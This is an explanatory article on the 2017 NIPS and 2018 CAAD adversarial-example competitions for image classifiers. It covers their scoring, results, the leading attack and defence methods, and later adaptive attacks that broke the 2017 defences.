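The programs processed pictures in batches of 100. For each batch, the organisers randomly drew a perturbation budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 on the 0 to 255 scale of pixel values and passed it to the attack program. If an attack changed a pixel value by more than the budget, they clipped the change. Attackers could not query the defences, because the organisers ran the programs in isolation. The teams got some feedback from three optional development rounds in August and September, which used the 1,000 public pictures.

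Each program had 500 seconds per batch, or five seconds per picture, which limited how many surrogates and steps an attack could use. *Kaggle NIPS Competitions 2017* describes the attack by toshi-k, who came fifth in the untargeted track. It targeted only three networks and stopped after 15 steps to finish in time, and toshi-k thought that more networks or more steps would easily have made it stronger. The contest therefore probably understates what the same methods could have done without a time limit.

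### How the points were counted

An untargeted attack a earned one point each time a defence mislabelled one of its pictures. Its score was the share of all possible points:

score(a) = (1 / (|D| · N)) · Σ_d Σₖ [d(a(Iₖ)) ≠ yₖ]

Here D is the set of defences, |D| is their number, N is the number of pictures, Iₖ is picture k and yₖ is its correct label. The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside them is true and 0 if it is false. For a targeted attack, the statement is d(a(Iₖ, tₖ)) = tₖ, where tₖ is the target label.

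A defence d earned one point for each altered picture it labelled correctly:

score(d) = (1 / (|A| · N)) · Σ_a Σₖ [d(a(Iₖ)) = yₖ]

Set A includes untargeted and targeted attacks. If a targeted attack caused a wrong label other than its target, the attack scored nothing, but the defence still lost the point.

A program that crashed or ran out of time earned no points for the pictures it missed. The organisers also ignored that program when they scored the other side, so a team could not gain points by making its opponents crash.

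These scores are averages over all opponents, and they alone decided the ranking. After the contest, the organisers also computed a worst-case score for each defence, its accuracy against whichever single attack hurt it most:

worst(d) = (1 / N) · min_a Σₖ [d(a(Iₖ)) = yₖ]

For an untargeted attack, the worst-case score is the share of pictures that fooled the defence most resistant to it.

### Results of the final round

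The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. The table shows the five best defences, the defence with the highest worst-case score, and the organisers' best baseline.

| Rank | Defence | Average score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% |
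| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Baseline: network from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The next table covers the untargeted attacks. The last column gives the median time an attack took to process 100 pictures.

| Rank | Untargeted attack | Average score | Worst-case score | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 78.2% | 13.6% | 423 |
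| 2 | Sangxia | 77.7% | 34.1% | 421 |
| 3 | Stanford & Sun | 77.4% | 27.2% | 497 |
| 4 | iwiwi | 76.9% | 13.5% | 76 |
| 5 | toshi-k | 75.6% | 33.2% | 448 |
| 44 | Baseline: fast gradient sign method | 34.6% | 1.7% | 17 |

TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, also won the targeted track, with 40.2%. The next four teams scored between 34.8% and 36.9%, and the best baseline came 24th with 20.0%. Every targeted attack had a worst-case score of zero.

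### Why the averages flatter

The organisers also published raw scores, which count the points before division. TSAIL's defence labelled 691,044 pictures correctly, and dividing that by its average of 0.953164 gives 725,000 pictures. At 5,000 pictures per attack, the organisers must have counted 145 of the 156 attacks. A single attack therefore decides at most 1/145 of a defence's score, or about 0.7 percentage points. An attack that cuts a defence to 11.8% costs it only

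(100 − 11.8) / 145 ≈ 0.6 points

That attack defeated TSAIL's defence on almost nine pictures out of ten, but it lowered the defence's average score only from 95.9% to 95.3%, so it had little effect on the ranking.

A real attacker would try to choose the most effective of the 145 attacks rather than pick one at random. Against the attack that most reduced its accuracy, TSAIL's defence labelled 592 of the 5,000 pictures correctly. Rafael Moraes's defence, which finished 24th, labelled 2,679 correctly against the attack that most reduced its own accuracy. On this evidence, someone who expected a capable attacker would have preferred Moraes's defence.

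Weak opponents also raised the average scores. The fast gradient sign method, a simple one-step attack from 2014, came 44th among the untargeted attacks, so about half of the entries did no better than it. About half of the defences finished below the best baseline, which made the attacks look stronger.

The winning attack's success rate depends heavily on the defences it is tested against. It averaged 78.2% over all the defences that counted. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, it averaged 66.4% over a group of top defences and official baselines. *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks* (2018) used the winning attack's settings and the contest's budgets, and reports an average of 33.6% for the top three defences alone. That is almost five times those defences' average error rate over all attacks in the contest, which was about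 7%.

The baseline defence's score depended on what attackers knew about it. In the first development round it came first of 70 entries with 95.3%, by coincidence the same score that won the final. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* then released the model's weights, so attackers could compute perturbations directly on it. In the final round it scored 77.3%, and one attack left it with only 93 correct labels out of 5,000. The attacks had also improved by then, and the final used new pictures, but a worst-case score of 1.9% is what one would expect from a direct attack on a network with no protection beyond its training.

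Moraes's defence used the same public network and randomly perturbed each picture before classifying it. This raised the worst-case score from 1.9% to 53.6%. But the attackers had finished their programs without knowing about that step, so the score does not measure how well the defence would work against an attacker who planned for it.

Even the worst-case scores are generous to the defences, because they cover only attacks that teams wrote without access to the final defences, and each score is based on one attack method used on every picture. An attacker who could choose the best method for each picture would do at least as well, and a later contest scored defences on that basis.

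Kurakin and colleagues acknowledge the gap and conclude that models can be quite accurate on average but still vulnerable to an attacker who finds the right examples. They also suggest that practical applications may be able to reach reasonable robustness when the attacker cannot see the model. The average scores support this suggestion only if most attackers are no better than the typical entrant.

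### TSAIL's untargeted attack

TSAIL ran its momentum attack for ten steps on eight surrogates at once. For each picture, the program averaged the surrogates' logits with these weights:

| Surrogate | Training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and a ResNet | Standard | 1/7.25 each |
| Two versions of Inception v3 and one of Inception-ResNet v2 | Ensemble adversarial training | 1/7.25 each |
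| Another version of Inception v3 | Ordinary adversarial training | 0.25/7.25 |

Seven networks had a weight of about 14% each, and the eighth had about 3%. The contest report lists the 101-layer version of ResNet, but the team's own paper, by Dong and colleagues, lists the 152-layer version.

The four adversarially trained networks made up 45% of the total weight. All were public, and one was the baseline defence that most final defence entries built on. Against many defences, the attack was therefore closer to a white-box attack than one would expect from the rules. It had access to the weights of a network inside the defence, but not to the steps the defenders had added around it.

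### Random transformations and smoothing

Sangxia Huang came second in both attack tracks, finishing only half a point behind TSAIL in the untargeted one. Against the defense that resisted it most, his attack succeeded on 34.1% of pictures, a much better worst-case score than TSAIL's and the highest of any attack.

He gave seven surrogates equal weight and looked for the altered picture x′ that maximised the average of

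J(fᵢ(T(x′)), ŷ)

over the surrogates fᵢ and over small random transformations T. The transformations were projective, which means that they can rotate, stretch or tilt a picture as if someone were viewing it from a slightly different angle. Nobody can compute the exact average over all such transformations, so the program averaged the gradients from a few random ones. It also added a little random noise before computing each gradient. The contest did not give attackers the correct labels, so ŷ is the label that a classifier of his own assigned to the original picture.

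Huang also saved time by changing the surrogates during the attack. Adversarially trained networks took longer to fool than undefended ones, which usually gave a wrong label after three or four steps. Keeping the undefended networks in the ensemble after that brought little benefit. He therefore chose the step size and surrogates for each step in advance, and tuned this schedule by trial and error on the development pictures.

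He tested the attack on 18,000 ImageNet pictures with a budget of 16, and held back three networks that the attack had not used.

| Network | Role | Pictures mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Surrogate | 96.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ensemble adversarial training | Surrogate | 87.4% |
| Inception v3, adversarial training | Surrogate | 83.7% |
| Inception v4 | Held out | 91.7% |
| Inception v3, ensemble adversarial training, first version | Held out | 62.8% |
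| Inception v3, ensemble adversarial training, second version | Held out | 58.1% |

The attack transferred to an ordinary network on almost every picture and to the two defended networks on well over half. These rates are slightly too high because he checked only that Inception v3 labelled the original pictures correctly, and the other networks would have mislabelled some of them even without the attack. The two defended networks also resembled his surrogates in design and training. His figures do not show how much the transformations added to the effect of combining the seven surrogates.

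The contest results give some further evidence that such changes help. toshi-k smoothed the gradient across neighbouring pixels and reached a worst-case score of 33.2%, close to Huang's and far above TSAIL's 13.6%. Many defences altered the picture before classifying it, and a perturbation that still works after a slight rotation or blur is more likely to fool them. Team erko, whose defence smoothed its input, reported that attacks with smoothed perturbations fooled defences like its own on as many as 50% to 60% of pictures. These attacks also differed in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of smoothing.

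### A network that produces the perturbations

The team iwiwi, from the Japanese company Preferred Networks, replaced the step-by-step search with a neural network trained in advance to produce perturbations. During training, the network altered a picture, eight public classifiers labelled the result, and the team adjusted the network's weights to raise the classifiers' losses. The network took the picture and the gradient of the strongest public defence as input, and produced a separate perturbation for each budget from 4 to 16.

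Akiba reports in *NIPS’17 Adversarial Learning Competition* that the team trained the network on 128 graphics processors. The heavy computation was done before the contest, so the finished program needed only 76 seconds per batch, while the other leading entries used most of the 500 seconds allowed. The network tended to erase fine textures such as fur and add patterns like the edges of jigsaw pieces. Many classifiers then labelled the picture "jigsaw puzzle", although nobody had instructed the network to aim for that label.

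The attack came fourth, but first in another participant's unofficial ranking, which gave more credit for beating strong opponents. Akiba attributes this to the attack's unusual design, which defenders had not prepared for. But its worst-case score was only 13.5%, so it was not effective against every strong defence.

### What the targeted scores measured

Targeted attackers found that their pictures did not transfer. FatFingers, which came third, attacked ten networks one at a time and tested the pictures on many others. The pictures lowered the other networks' accuracy but almost never produced the target label. TSAIL saw no targeted transfer, so it aimed its entry at several widely used public networks, hoping that defenders had used them too.

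Dong and colleagues computed targeted pictures on six networks and tested them on a seventh, using a perturbation limit of 48, three times the contest's maximum. The six networks gave the target label almost every time. Held-out networks with standard training gave the target label to between 11.4% and 17.6% of pictures, compared with less than 1% for one with ensemble adversarial training.

TSAIL's targeted program therefore concentrated on a few likely networks. With a budget of 4, it attacked only the standard Inception v3 (weight 1/3) and the public baseline defence (weight 2/3). With larger budgets, it gave these two 4/11 each and added three adversarially trained versions of Inception v3 at 1/11 each. It also rounded each value of the accumulated gradient to a whole number between −2 and 2, instead of taking its sign. Pixels with a strong gradient could then move twice as far in one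 step, and those with a very weak one did not move.

FatFingers concentrated on fooling every known network in its ensemble, and averaged the networks' losses instead of their probabilities. If one network gives the target label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.0001, the average probability is already 0.45, and slightly raising the second network's logit for the target would barely change it. If the attack averages the losses, the second network's loss of 9.2 dominates the total, and the gradient for that network's target logit is about 4,500 times as large. The team also adjusted how many steps it used on each network, because adversarially trained ones took much longer to fool.

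Sangxia Huang dropped his random transformations for targeted attacks because they sharply reduced success even on the surrogates. The altered pictures still caused mistakes, but rarely the intended ones. He concluded that his targeted attack did not transfer well and was not robust to changes in the picture.

The winning score of 40.2% is therefore little evidence of how well attacks transfer to unfamiliar models. An attack would get about the same score by hitting the target on every picture against 42 of the 105 defences that counted and on none against the rest, although the real hits were probably more spread out. Most defences contained a public network that the attackers had also downloaded, so the score mainly reflects how well a team guessed which networks its opponents had used, and how often its perturbations survived the processing applied before those networks. The worst-case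 scores of zero are consistent with this, because every targeted attack failed to hit the target on any picture against at least one defence.

The time limit may have made targeted transfer look harder than it was. TSAIL ran its targeted attack for 20 or 40 steps and toshi-k for 14, but Zhao, Liu and Larson later found that simple targeted attacks need many more steps to transfer well. *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks* (2021) avoided the long search by training 20 networks in advance, each of which could produce perturbations for 50 target labels. This method clearly outperformed the top targeted entries from 2017 under the contest's settings.

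## How did the winning defences of 2017 work, and did they hold up?

Many of the final defence entries started from the network that *Ensemble Adversarial Training* released after the first development round. The teams that came first, second and fourth also altered each picture before classifying it. TSAIL trained a network to clean the picture, iyswim resized it at random, and erko smoothed it with a filter.

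### Training on borrowed adversarial examples

Adversarial training on ImageNet used one-step attacks at the time, because iterated attacks multiply the computation needed for training. A network can lower its loss on one-step examples by becoming robust, or by a form of gradient masking in which the loss becomes so jagged around each picture that a single gradient no longer leads the attack towards a high loss.

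*Ensemble Adversarial Training* found signs of this in an adversarially trained Inception v3. A one-step attack reached on average 19% of an iterated attack's loss on a standard Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. A slightly modified attack exposed the weakness by using half of its budget of 16 on random changes to the pixel values and the other half on a gradient step from there. It raised the adversarially trained network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps raised it only to 58.3%, which showed that the gradient was a worse guide than a random direction close to the original picture.

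Ensemble adversarial training computes some of its adversarial examples on networks other than the one being trained. For each batch of training pictures, the program picks either the network in training or one of a few finished networks, computes one-step perturbations on it, and applies them to half of the pictures. Training cannot weaken the perturbations that come from a finished network, so the new network has to learn to classify those pictures correctly. For the released network, an Inception-ResNet v2, the finished networks were a standard Inception v3 and a standard Inception-ResNet v2.

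The table shows error rates for three versions of Inception-ResNet v2 with a budget of 16. The last column gives the highest error rate across 20 attacks computed on networks not used in training.

| Training | Clean pictures | One-step attack on the network itself | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Adversarial training | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

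Transferred attacks raised the ensemble-trained network's error rate only about 7 percentage points above its rate on unaltered images. The method gave little protection against an attacker who had the network's weights, since iterated attacks worked about as well as they did after ordinary adversarial training. The paper's theoretical guarantee covers only future attacks that are not much stronger, on average, than the ones used in training. The iterated attacks in the test transferred poorly, so the strongest of the 20 attacks were versions of the fast gradient sign method. Soon afterwards, adding momentum to iterated attacks made them transfer well.

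### TSAIL's denoiser

TSAIL put a second network, a denoiser, in front of the classifier. The denoiser D receives an altered picture x*, estimates the perturbation and subtracts it:

x̂ = x* − D(x*)

Its design, called a U-net, shrinks the picture in stages and enlarges it again, with side connections that carry fine detail across.

In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) first trained a denoiser to make the cleaned picture x̂ match the original x pixel by pixel. This hardly helped against perturbations computed on the classifier. The denoiser removed much of the noise, but the small remainder grew from layer to layer inside the classifier, and by the last layers the disturbance was nearly as large as without a denoiser.

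They therefore compared the classifier's responses to the two pictures instead of the pixels:

L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖₁

Here f_l is the classifier's output at a late layer l, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. Training changes only the denoiser's weights. The table gives the accuracy of Inception v3 with different defences and a budget of 16. The last row shows the version of the denoiser that compares logits.

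| Defence | Clean pictures | Attacks on standard Inception v3 | Attacks transferred from Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.4% | 41.0% |
| Denoiser trained on pixels | 75.3% | 13.8% | 55.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Denoiser trained on logits | 76.2% | 69.2% | 72.2% |

The denoisers have an advantage in the middle column, because their training data included pictures made with the same attacks. The last column is a fairer test, and the logit denoiser still led there by ten points. It was also trained on only 30,000 photographs, compared with the 1.2 million used for ensemble adversarial training. Liao and colleagues trained another copy without 250 of the 1,000 classes, and it still raised accuracy on transferred attacks against those classes from 41.7% to 72.2%.

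The denoised images were noisier than the adversarial ones. The denoiser removed part of the perturbation, but it also added changes that pushed the classifier back towards the right answer, so Liao and colleagues describe it as an "anti-adversarial transformer".

For the contest, TSAIL trained denoisers for four classifiers, two of which had been through ensemble adversarial training, and averaged the classifiers' logits. It trained the denoisers on 14 kinds of attack, all with a perturbation budget of 16, by comparing features in each classifier's last convolutional layer.

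### Random resizing and padding

The defence by Cihang Xie and four colleagues, who entered as iyswim, needed no extra training. Their program enlarged each picture from 299 pixels across to a random size between 310 and 330, placed it at a random position in a 331-by-331 frame, and filled the rest with zeros. A 310-pixel picture fits in the frame in 484 positions, and a 330-pixel picture in four. All the sizes together allow 3,794 arrangements, or twice as many with the mirror images that the team also used. The program classified 30 random arrangements of each picture with the released ensemble-trained network and averaged the results.

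The team expected iterated perturbations to depend on the exact position of each pixel, so *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) tested a version of the defence limited to the four possible positions of a 330-pixel picture. Iterated perturbations computed for one position transferred much less well to the others, even though the picture had shifted by one pixel. One-step perturbations did transfer between positions, but they failed when the defence used an adversarially trained network. In the contest entry, randomization therefore covered iterated attacks and adversarial training covered one-step attacks.

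### Berdibekov's median filter

Yerkebulan Berdibekov, who entered alone as erko, replaced each pixel value with the median of a 2-by-2 block. If one value in a block is 116 and the other three are close to 100, the median is close to 100, so the filter removes the outlier. He passed the filtered picture to several adversarially trained networks and averaged their predictions.

Kurakin and colleagues include his error rates at a budget of 16, with and without the filter. The attacks in these tests did not take the filter into account. Inception v4 had standard training, and none of the attacks used it as a surrogate.

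| Surrogates | Inception v4, no filter | Inception v4, filter | Four adversarially trained networks, no filter | Four adversarially trained networks, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 42.5% | 40.0% | 12.5% | 14.4% |
| Seven standard networks | 80.6% | 75.6% | 28.8% | 35.0% |
| The four adversarially trained networks | 21.9% | 22.5% | 100% | 39.4% |
| Nine networks, including those four | 62.5% | 57.5% | 99.4% | 43.1% |

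The filter made a large difference only when the attacker computed the perturbations on the defence's own networks. Against perturbations from standard networks, the filtered defence did slightly worse than the unfiltered one. All the rates are multiples of 1/160, so Berdibekov probably used 160 pictures. A gap of six points is then only ten pictures, but the fall from 100% to 39.4% is far too large to be chance.

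The filter hardly helped Inception v4, so Berdibekov suspected that it does not clean the picture. It may instead shift the picture just enough that a perturbation fitted closely to one network's weights stops working on that network. An attacker who includes the filter in the calculation can fit the perturbation to the filtered picture.

### Attacks that took the defence into account

TSAIL's denoiser is an ordinary neural network, so an attacker who has it can treat denoiser and classifier as one longer network. Backpropagation then gives the gradient of

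J(f(x − D(x)), y)

with respect to the pixels, where f is the classifier and y the correct label. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran standard projected gradient descent on the code and weights that the defenders had published. With a budget of only 4, accuracy fell to 0%, and every targeted attack succeeded. Liao and colleagues had measured 75.2% at the same budget, but against perturbations computed without the denoiser.

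Random resizing needs a slightly different attack, because the attacker cannot know which arrangement the defence will pick, and the gradient for one arrangement may be useless for the next. Xie's team had tried attacking a small fixed group of arrangements together, and the strongest version cut Inception v3's accuracy to 32.8% on pictures it had originally labelled correctly. The team called attacking a much larger number "computationally impossible".

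Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that the attacker only needs a sample. At each step their attack draws new random arrangements t₁ to tₙ and follows the average gradient

(1/n) · Σᵢ ∇J(f(tᵢ(x)), y)

This favours changes that work in most arrangements, as random resizing does in transfer attacks. The fixed group had failed because the perturbation overfitted to its members. With a budget of about 8, the new attack reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%. Every targeted attack also succeeded, even though the researchers counted a success only if the defended network gave the wrong label all ten times out of ten.

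The test used an Inception v3 network with ordinary training, while the contest entry used an ensemble-trained network. The result shows that resizing alone does not protect against an informed attacker. Combining resizing with ensemble training may be somewhat harder to break, but iterated attacks already defeat the ensemble-trained network when the attacker has its weights.

Some preprocessing steps, such as JPEG compression, have no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues got around this by running the real step when computing the network's answer, but treating it during backpropagation as if it had left the picture unchanged. The approximation works because preprocessing has to keep the picture nearly the same, or the classifier would fail on clean photographs. Combined with averaging, it reduced the strongest of a set of published image-transformation defences to 0% accuracy. Neither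 paper tested Berdibekov's filter, but the same reasoning applies to it. In their joint contest report, the organisers and winning teams also accept that preprocessing defences fail against an attacker who knows about them.

The two attack papers covered much more than the contest. Seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, relied on some form of gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those seven completely and one partly. They left out ensemble adversarial training because it claimed security only against black-box attacks.

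### How much should the attacker know?

The defenders could answer that nobody in the contest had faced such an attacker. Kurakin and colleagues pointed out that iyswim's random layers were unknown to every attacker. Liao and colleagues argued that protection from black-box attacks is more useful because attackers in practice rarely have a system's weights. They conceded in a footnote that the attacks they call "white-box" are oblivious, meaning that the attacker knows the classifier but does not know that a denoiser is placed in front of it.

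Athalye and Carlini reject that assumption. In earlier work, Carlini had helped define the oblivious attacker as an extremely weak opponent whose success would show that a defence was hopeless. They argue that withstanding such an attacker proves little, because many older defences already did so and a serious attacker would expect some defence and try to get round it. They add that a black-box attacker may know which kind of defence is in use without knowing the exact weights.

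Athalye, Carlini and Wagner asked researchers to test every defence with an adaptive attack, one designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. They thought a realistic test should at least tell attackers the network's design and training method and let them query it. The contest gave attackers none of this for the final entries, though they could guess some of it from the public networks.

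Both attack papers used the defences' own weights to compute gradients, so they did not refute the defenders' whole claim. Athalye and Carlini said that, in their experience, defences that fail white-box attacks tend to fail black-box ones too, but they did not test this for the denoiser in their note. A company that kept its weights secret could still have hoped that the 2017 defences would protect it.

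### The translation-invariant attack

In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) tested that hope using only transferred examples. Three of the four researchers had been on the TSAIL team. The researchers first mapped which parts of a picture most affected each network's answer. Standard networks relied on similar regions to one another, but the defended networks relied on different ones, so a perturbation fitted to one surrogate's regions could miss the parts that a defended network used.

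To make the perturbation less dependent on exact positions, the attack looks for an altered picture x′ that fools the surrogate in many slightly shifted copies. Within the usual budget, it maximises

Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ · J(Tᵢⱼ(x′), y)

where Tᵢⱼ shifts the picture by i pixels in one direction and j in the other, and the weights wᵢⱼ are smaller for larger shifts. With shifts of up to 7 pixels each way, there are 15 × 15 = 225 copies, and a direct calculation would need a gradient for each.

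The researchers found a way to use just one. Convolutional networks respond in nearly the same way to a picture and to a slightly shifted copy, so the gradients are nearly the same too. The attack computes the gradient once, shifts it 225 times and takes the weighted average. This amounts to blurring the gradient, an operation known as convolution and written with an asterisk. For the fast gradient sign method, the result is

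x_adv = x + ε · sign(W * ∇J(x, y))

where W is the 15-by-15 grid of weights. Suppose three neighbouring entries of the gradient are +4, −2 and +4, and the weights are ¼, ½ and ¼. The blurred middle entry is 1 − 1 + 1 = +1, so the middle pixel value now rises with its neighbours instead of falling. The perturbation becomes smoother, and the attack takes about as long as before. The same blurring works at every step of an iterated attack.

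The researchers altered the contest's 1,000 development pictures with perturbations computed on four standard networks together, changing no pixel value by more than 16. The table shows how many of the altered pictures each of four defences mislabelled.

| Attack | Ensemble-trained network | TSAIL's denoiser | Resizing and padding | Third-placed entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 13.4% | 4.9% | 13.8% | 19.8% |
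| Momentum | 32.8% | 38.6% | 32.8% | 43.9% |
| Momentum, translation-invariant | 69.6% | 73.3% | 68.3% | 71.4% |
| Random resizing | 45.9% | 57.7% | 51.7% | 63.7% |
| Random resizing, translation-invariant | 78.0% | 82.6% | 81.4% | 83.1% |

The strongest attack succeeded on an average of 82% of pictures across eight defences, without any queries and without using any defended network as a surrogate. Its random resizing came from *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, in which Xie and several of his contest teammates turned the idea behind their own defence into an attack. That paper's strongest attack had already averaged a 73.0% success rate against a group of top contest defences and official baselines. Attacks using a single surrogate were much less effective. With Inception v3 alone, the translation-invariant version fooled the denoiser on 38.3% of pictures,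 up from 9.7% without blurring.

Smooth perturbations may also survive preprocessing better, as the smoothed attacks in the contest suggested. This cannot fully explain the gain, because it was just as large on the ensemble-trained network, which does no preprocessing.

The same table suggests why resizing had looked so effective in 2017. Iyswim's entry put random resizing in front of the ensemble-trained network, and it did no better against these transferred perturbations than the network alone. In the contest, adding resizing had raised the average score by 15 points, probably because it disrupted the many perturbations that attackers had computed directly on the public network. Berdibekov's filter showed the same pattern.

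The 82% overstates the gap between this test and the contest. Dong and colleagues used the contest's largest budget for every picture, whereas the organisers drew budgets from 4 to 16. The attack was also only partly oblivious to the defences. Its perturbations came from standard networks alone, but the researchers designed the method around how defended networks behave, and chose the size of the blur by testing it against some of the same defences on the same pictures. An attacker could do the same with public copies of similar defences, without access to the victim's weights. The attack ran ten steps on four surrogates, half as many surrogates as TSAIL's contest entry used, so a team that had thought of blurring the gradient this way could probably have entered it in 2017.

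## What did later competitions find when the rules changed?

Suppose a defence labels ten images correctly, and three attacks each produce altered copies of all ten. The first attack fools the defence on two images, the second on three others and the third on one more. The defence labels 24 of the 30 copies correctly, so its average score is 80%. Its worst-case score is 70%, because the most effective attack fools it on three of the ten images. Its all-or-nothing score is 40%, because it labels only four images correctly under every attack.

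In the notation of the 2017 contest, the all-or-nothing score of a defence d is

all(d) = (1 / N) · Σₖ min_a [d(a(Iₖ)) = yₖ]

Here the minimum is inside the sum, so the attacker can use whichever attack works best on each image, whereas the worst-case score requires the same attack on every image.

Adding an attack can lower the all-or-nothing score but never raise it, and the drop depends on how much the attacks overlap. If the three attacks had all fooled the defence on images from the same group of three, the score would have stayed at 70%. With 48 attacks that each fool the defence on a different 1% of the images, the average and worst-case scores are both 99%, but the all-or-nothing score is 52%. Readers therefore need to know the number and variety of attacks to interpret the percentage.

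### CAAD 2018

The Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses, or CAAD, used this stricter score for its defence track in 2018. Its rules were otherwise close to those of 2017, though Sharma and colleagues, who entered all three tracks, list two other changes. The organisers fixed the perturbation budget at 32, twice the previous maximum, and told the teams in advance. They also cut the computing time per picture from five seconds to one, on a faster graphics processor.

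*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) reports that the winning defence labelled 50.6% of the pictures correctly against all 48 attacks, and the runner-up 40.8%. Every other entry stayed below 10%, and many below 1%. Cihang Xie, whose team had come second in 2017 with random resizing, this time relied on adversarial training and a change to the network's design.

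Xie and colleagues also applied the new score to TSAIL's denoiser, the 2017 winner, using that year's five best attacks, a budget of 32 and ImageNet's validation images. The denoiser scored 0.04%, or 13.4% without the attacks by iwiwi and toshi-k, which hurt it most.

The fall from 95.3% to 0.04% has several causes. In the 2017 final, one attack had already cut the denoiser's accuracy to 11.8%, so its all-or-nothing score on those pictures could not have been higher. The larger budget and harder pictures probably account for much of the remaining drop. TSAIL had also trained its denoisers only on perturbations with a budget of 16, though the same was true of the network that won in 2018.

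### Feature denoising

Xie and colleagues plotted the features inside a ResNet-50 and found that a clean picture produced strong responses mostly around the object, while an altered copy also produced them in irrelevant parts of the picture. Their new defence cleans the features inside the network, whereas TSAIL had cleaned the pixels before classification.

It does so with denoising blocks placed between the ordinary layers. At each position i in the picture, a layer has a list of features xᵢ, and the block computes the average

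yᵢ = (1 / C) · Σⱼ w(xᵢ, xⱼ) · xⱼ

over all positions j. The weight w is larger for positions with similar features, and C rescales the sum. If a perturbation creates a stray response in one patch of sky, for example, the average mixes it with the many other patches of sky that lack it.

Averaging can also remove useful detail. The block therefore passes yᵢ through a small learned layer and adds the result to the original features, so training determines how much the cleaning changes them. Without the learned layer, accuracy under a 100-step white-box attack fell from 45.5% to 36.8%, and without adding back the original features, the network failed to train.

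The researchers trained the whole network only on adversarial examples, each computed with 30 steps of projected gradient descent and a budget of 16. This takes about 30 times as much computation as ordinary training. Training one ResNet-152 without denoising blocks took about 52 hours on 128 graphics processors.

Most of the robustness came from this training. Under a 10-step white-box attack with a budget of 16, the ResNet-152 without blocks reached 52.5% accuracy, and four denoising blocks raised that to 55.7%. The best earlier result was 27.9%, on a different network. With 2,000 steps, the two versions reached 39.2% and 42.6%. Against the five transferred attacks from 2017, the blocks raised the all-or-nothing score from 43.1% to 46.4%. Part of that gain came from the extra layers, since four blocks with the averaging step removed scored 44.1%.

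The contest entry was a different network, a ResNeXt-101 with denoising blocks throughout. Its accuracy was 56.0% against a 10-step attack and 40.4% against a 100-step attack. All these white-box attacks used randomly chosen target labels. An untargeted attack is easier, so it would probably have reduced the networks' accuracy further.

Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures. The ResNet-152 with four blocks labelled 65.3% of ImageNet's validation pictures correctly after adversarial training, compared with 79.1% after ordinary training.

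The contest tested this defence only against attackers who could neither see nor query the network. But its score is more believable than TSAIL's from 2017, because the defence also kept much of its accuracy in white-box tests, where the attacker had its weights and could compute gradients through the denoising blocks.

### The attacks that won CAAD 2018

Sharma and colleagues won both attack tracks. They first tried TSAIL's momentum attack on eight surrogates, but had to cut it from ten steps to seven to meet the new time limit. It placed only seventh in a development round.

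They replaced it with a network trained in advance to produce perturbations, as iwiwi had done in 2017, so the time limit hardly mattered. The network had learned to make perturbations of up to 16, and they doubled its output. Doubling works for untargeted attacks because a larger perturbation usually makes a wrong label more likely.

The table gives success rates on the 1,000 development pictures with a budget of 32. NASNet is an undefended network that neither attack used as a surrogate.

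| Model attacked | Momentum, seven steps | Perturbation network |
|---|---|---|
| NASNet | 92.9% | 100% |
| Ensemble-trained network | 98.5% | 99.9% |
| TSAIL's denoiser | 69.9% | 100% |
| Resizing and padding | 71.5% | 99.9% |
| Sharma and colleagues' four-level defence | 60.4% | 98.0% |

Both attacks had used the public ensemble-trained network as a surrogate, and the two defences from 2017 also contained that network. Therefore, only the NASNet figures measure transfer to a completely unfamiliar network.

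No ready-made perturbation network existed for targeted attacks, and the team lacked the resources to train one. Instead, it improved the momentum attack by randomly resizing the image before computing each gradient and then blurring the gradient. The next table shows how often each version produced the chosen label.

| Targeted attack | Steps | NASNet | TSAIL's denoiser | Resizing and padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
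| Momentum | 10 | 0.12% | 0% | 0.05% |
| Momentum | 1,000 | 0.52% | 0% | 0.84% |
| With random resizing | 10 | 0.86% | 0.05% | 17.6% |
| With random resizing | 1,000 | 71.5% | 68.9% | 90.5% |
| With blurring | 10 | 29.6% | 62.9% | 45.3% |
| With both | 10 | 45.9% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

The leading teams in 2017 had concluded that targeted examples hardly transfer, but these results show that the poor transfer was due to the attacks. Taking more steps did not help by itself, but a long run with random resizing succeeded on most pictures. Blurring gave large gains within the time limit, though Sharma and colleagues could not explain why it worked so well. The following year, Dong, Pang and colleagues derived the same operation from small shifts of the picture.

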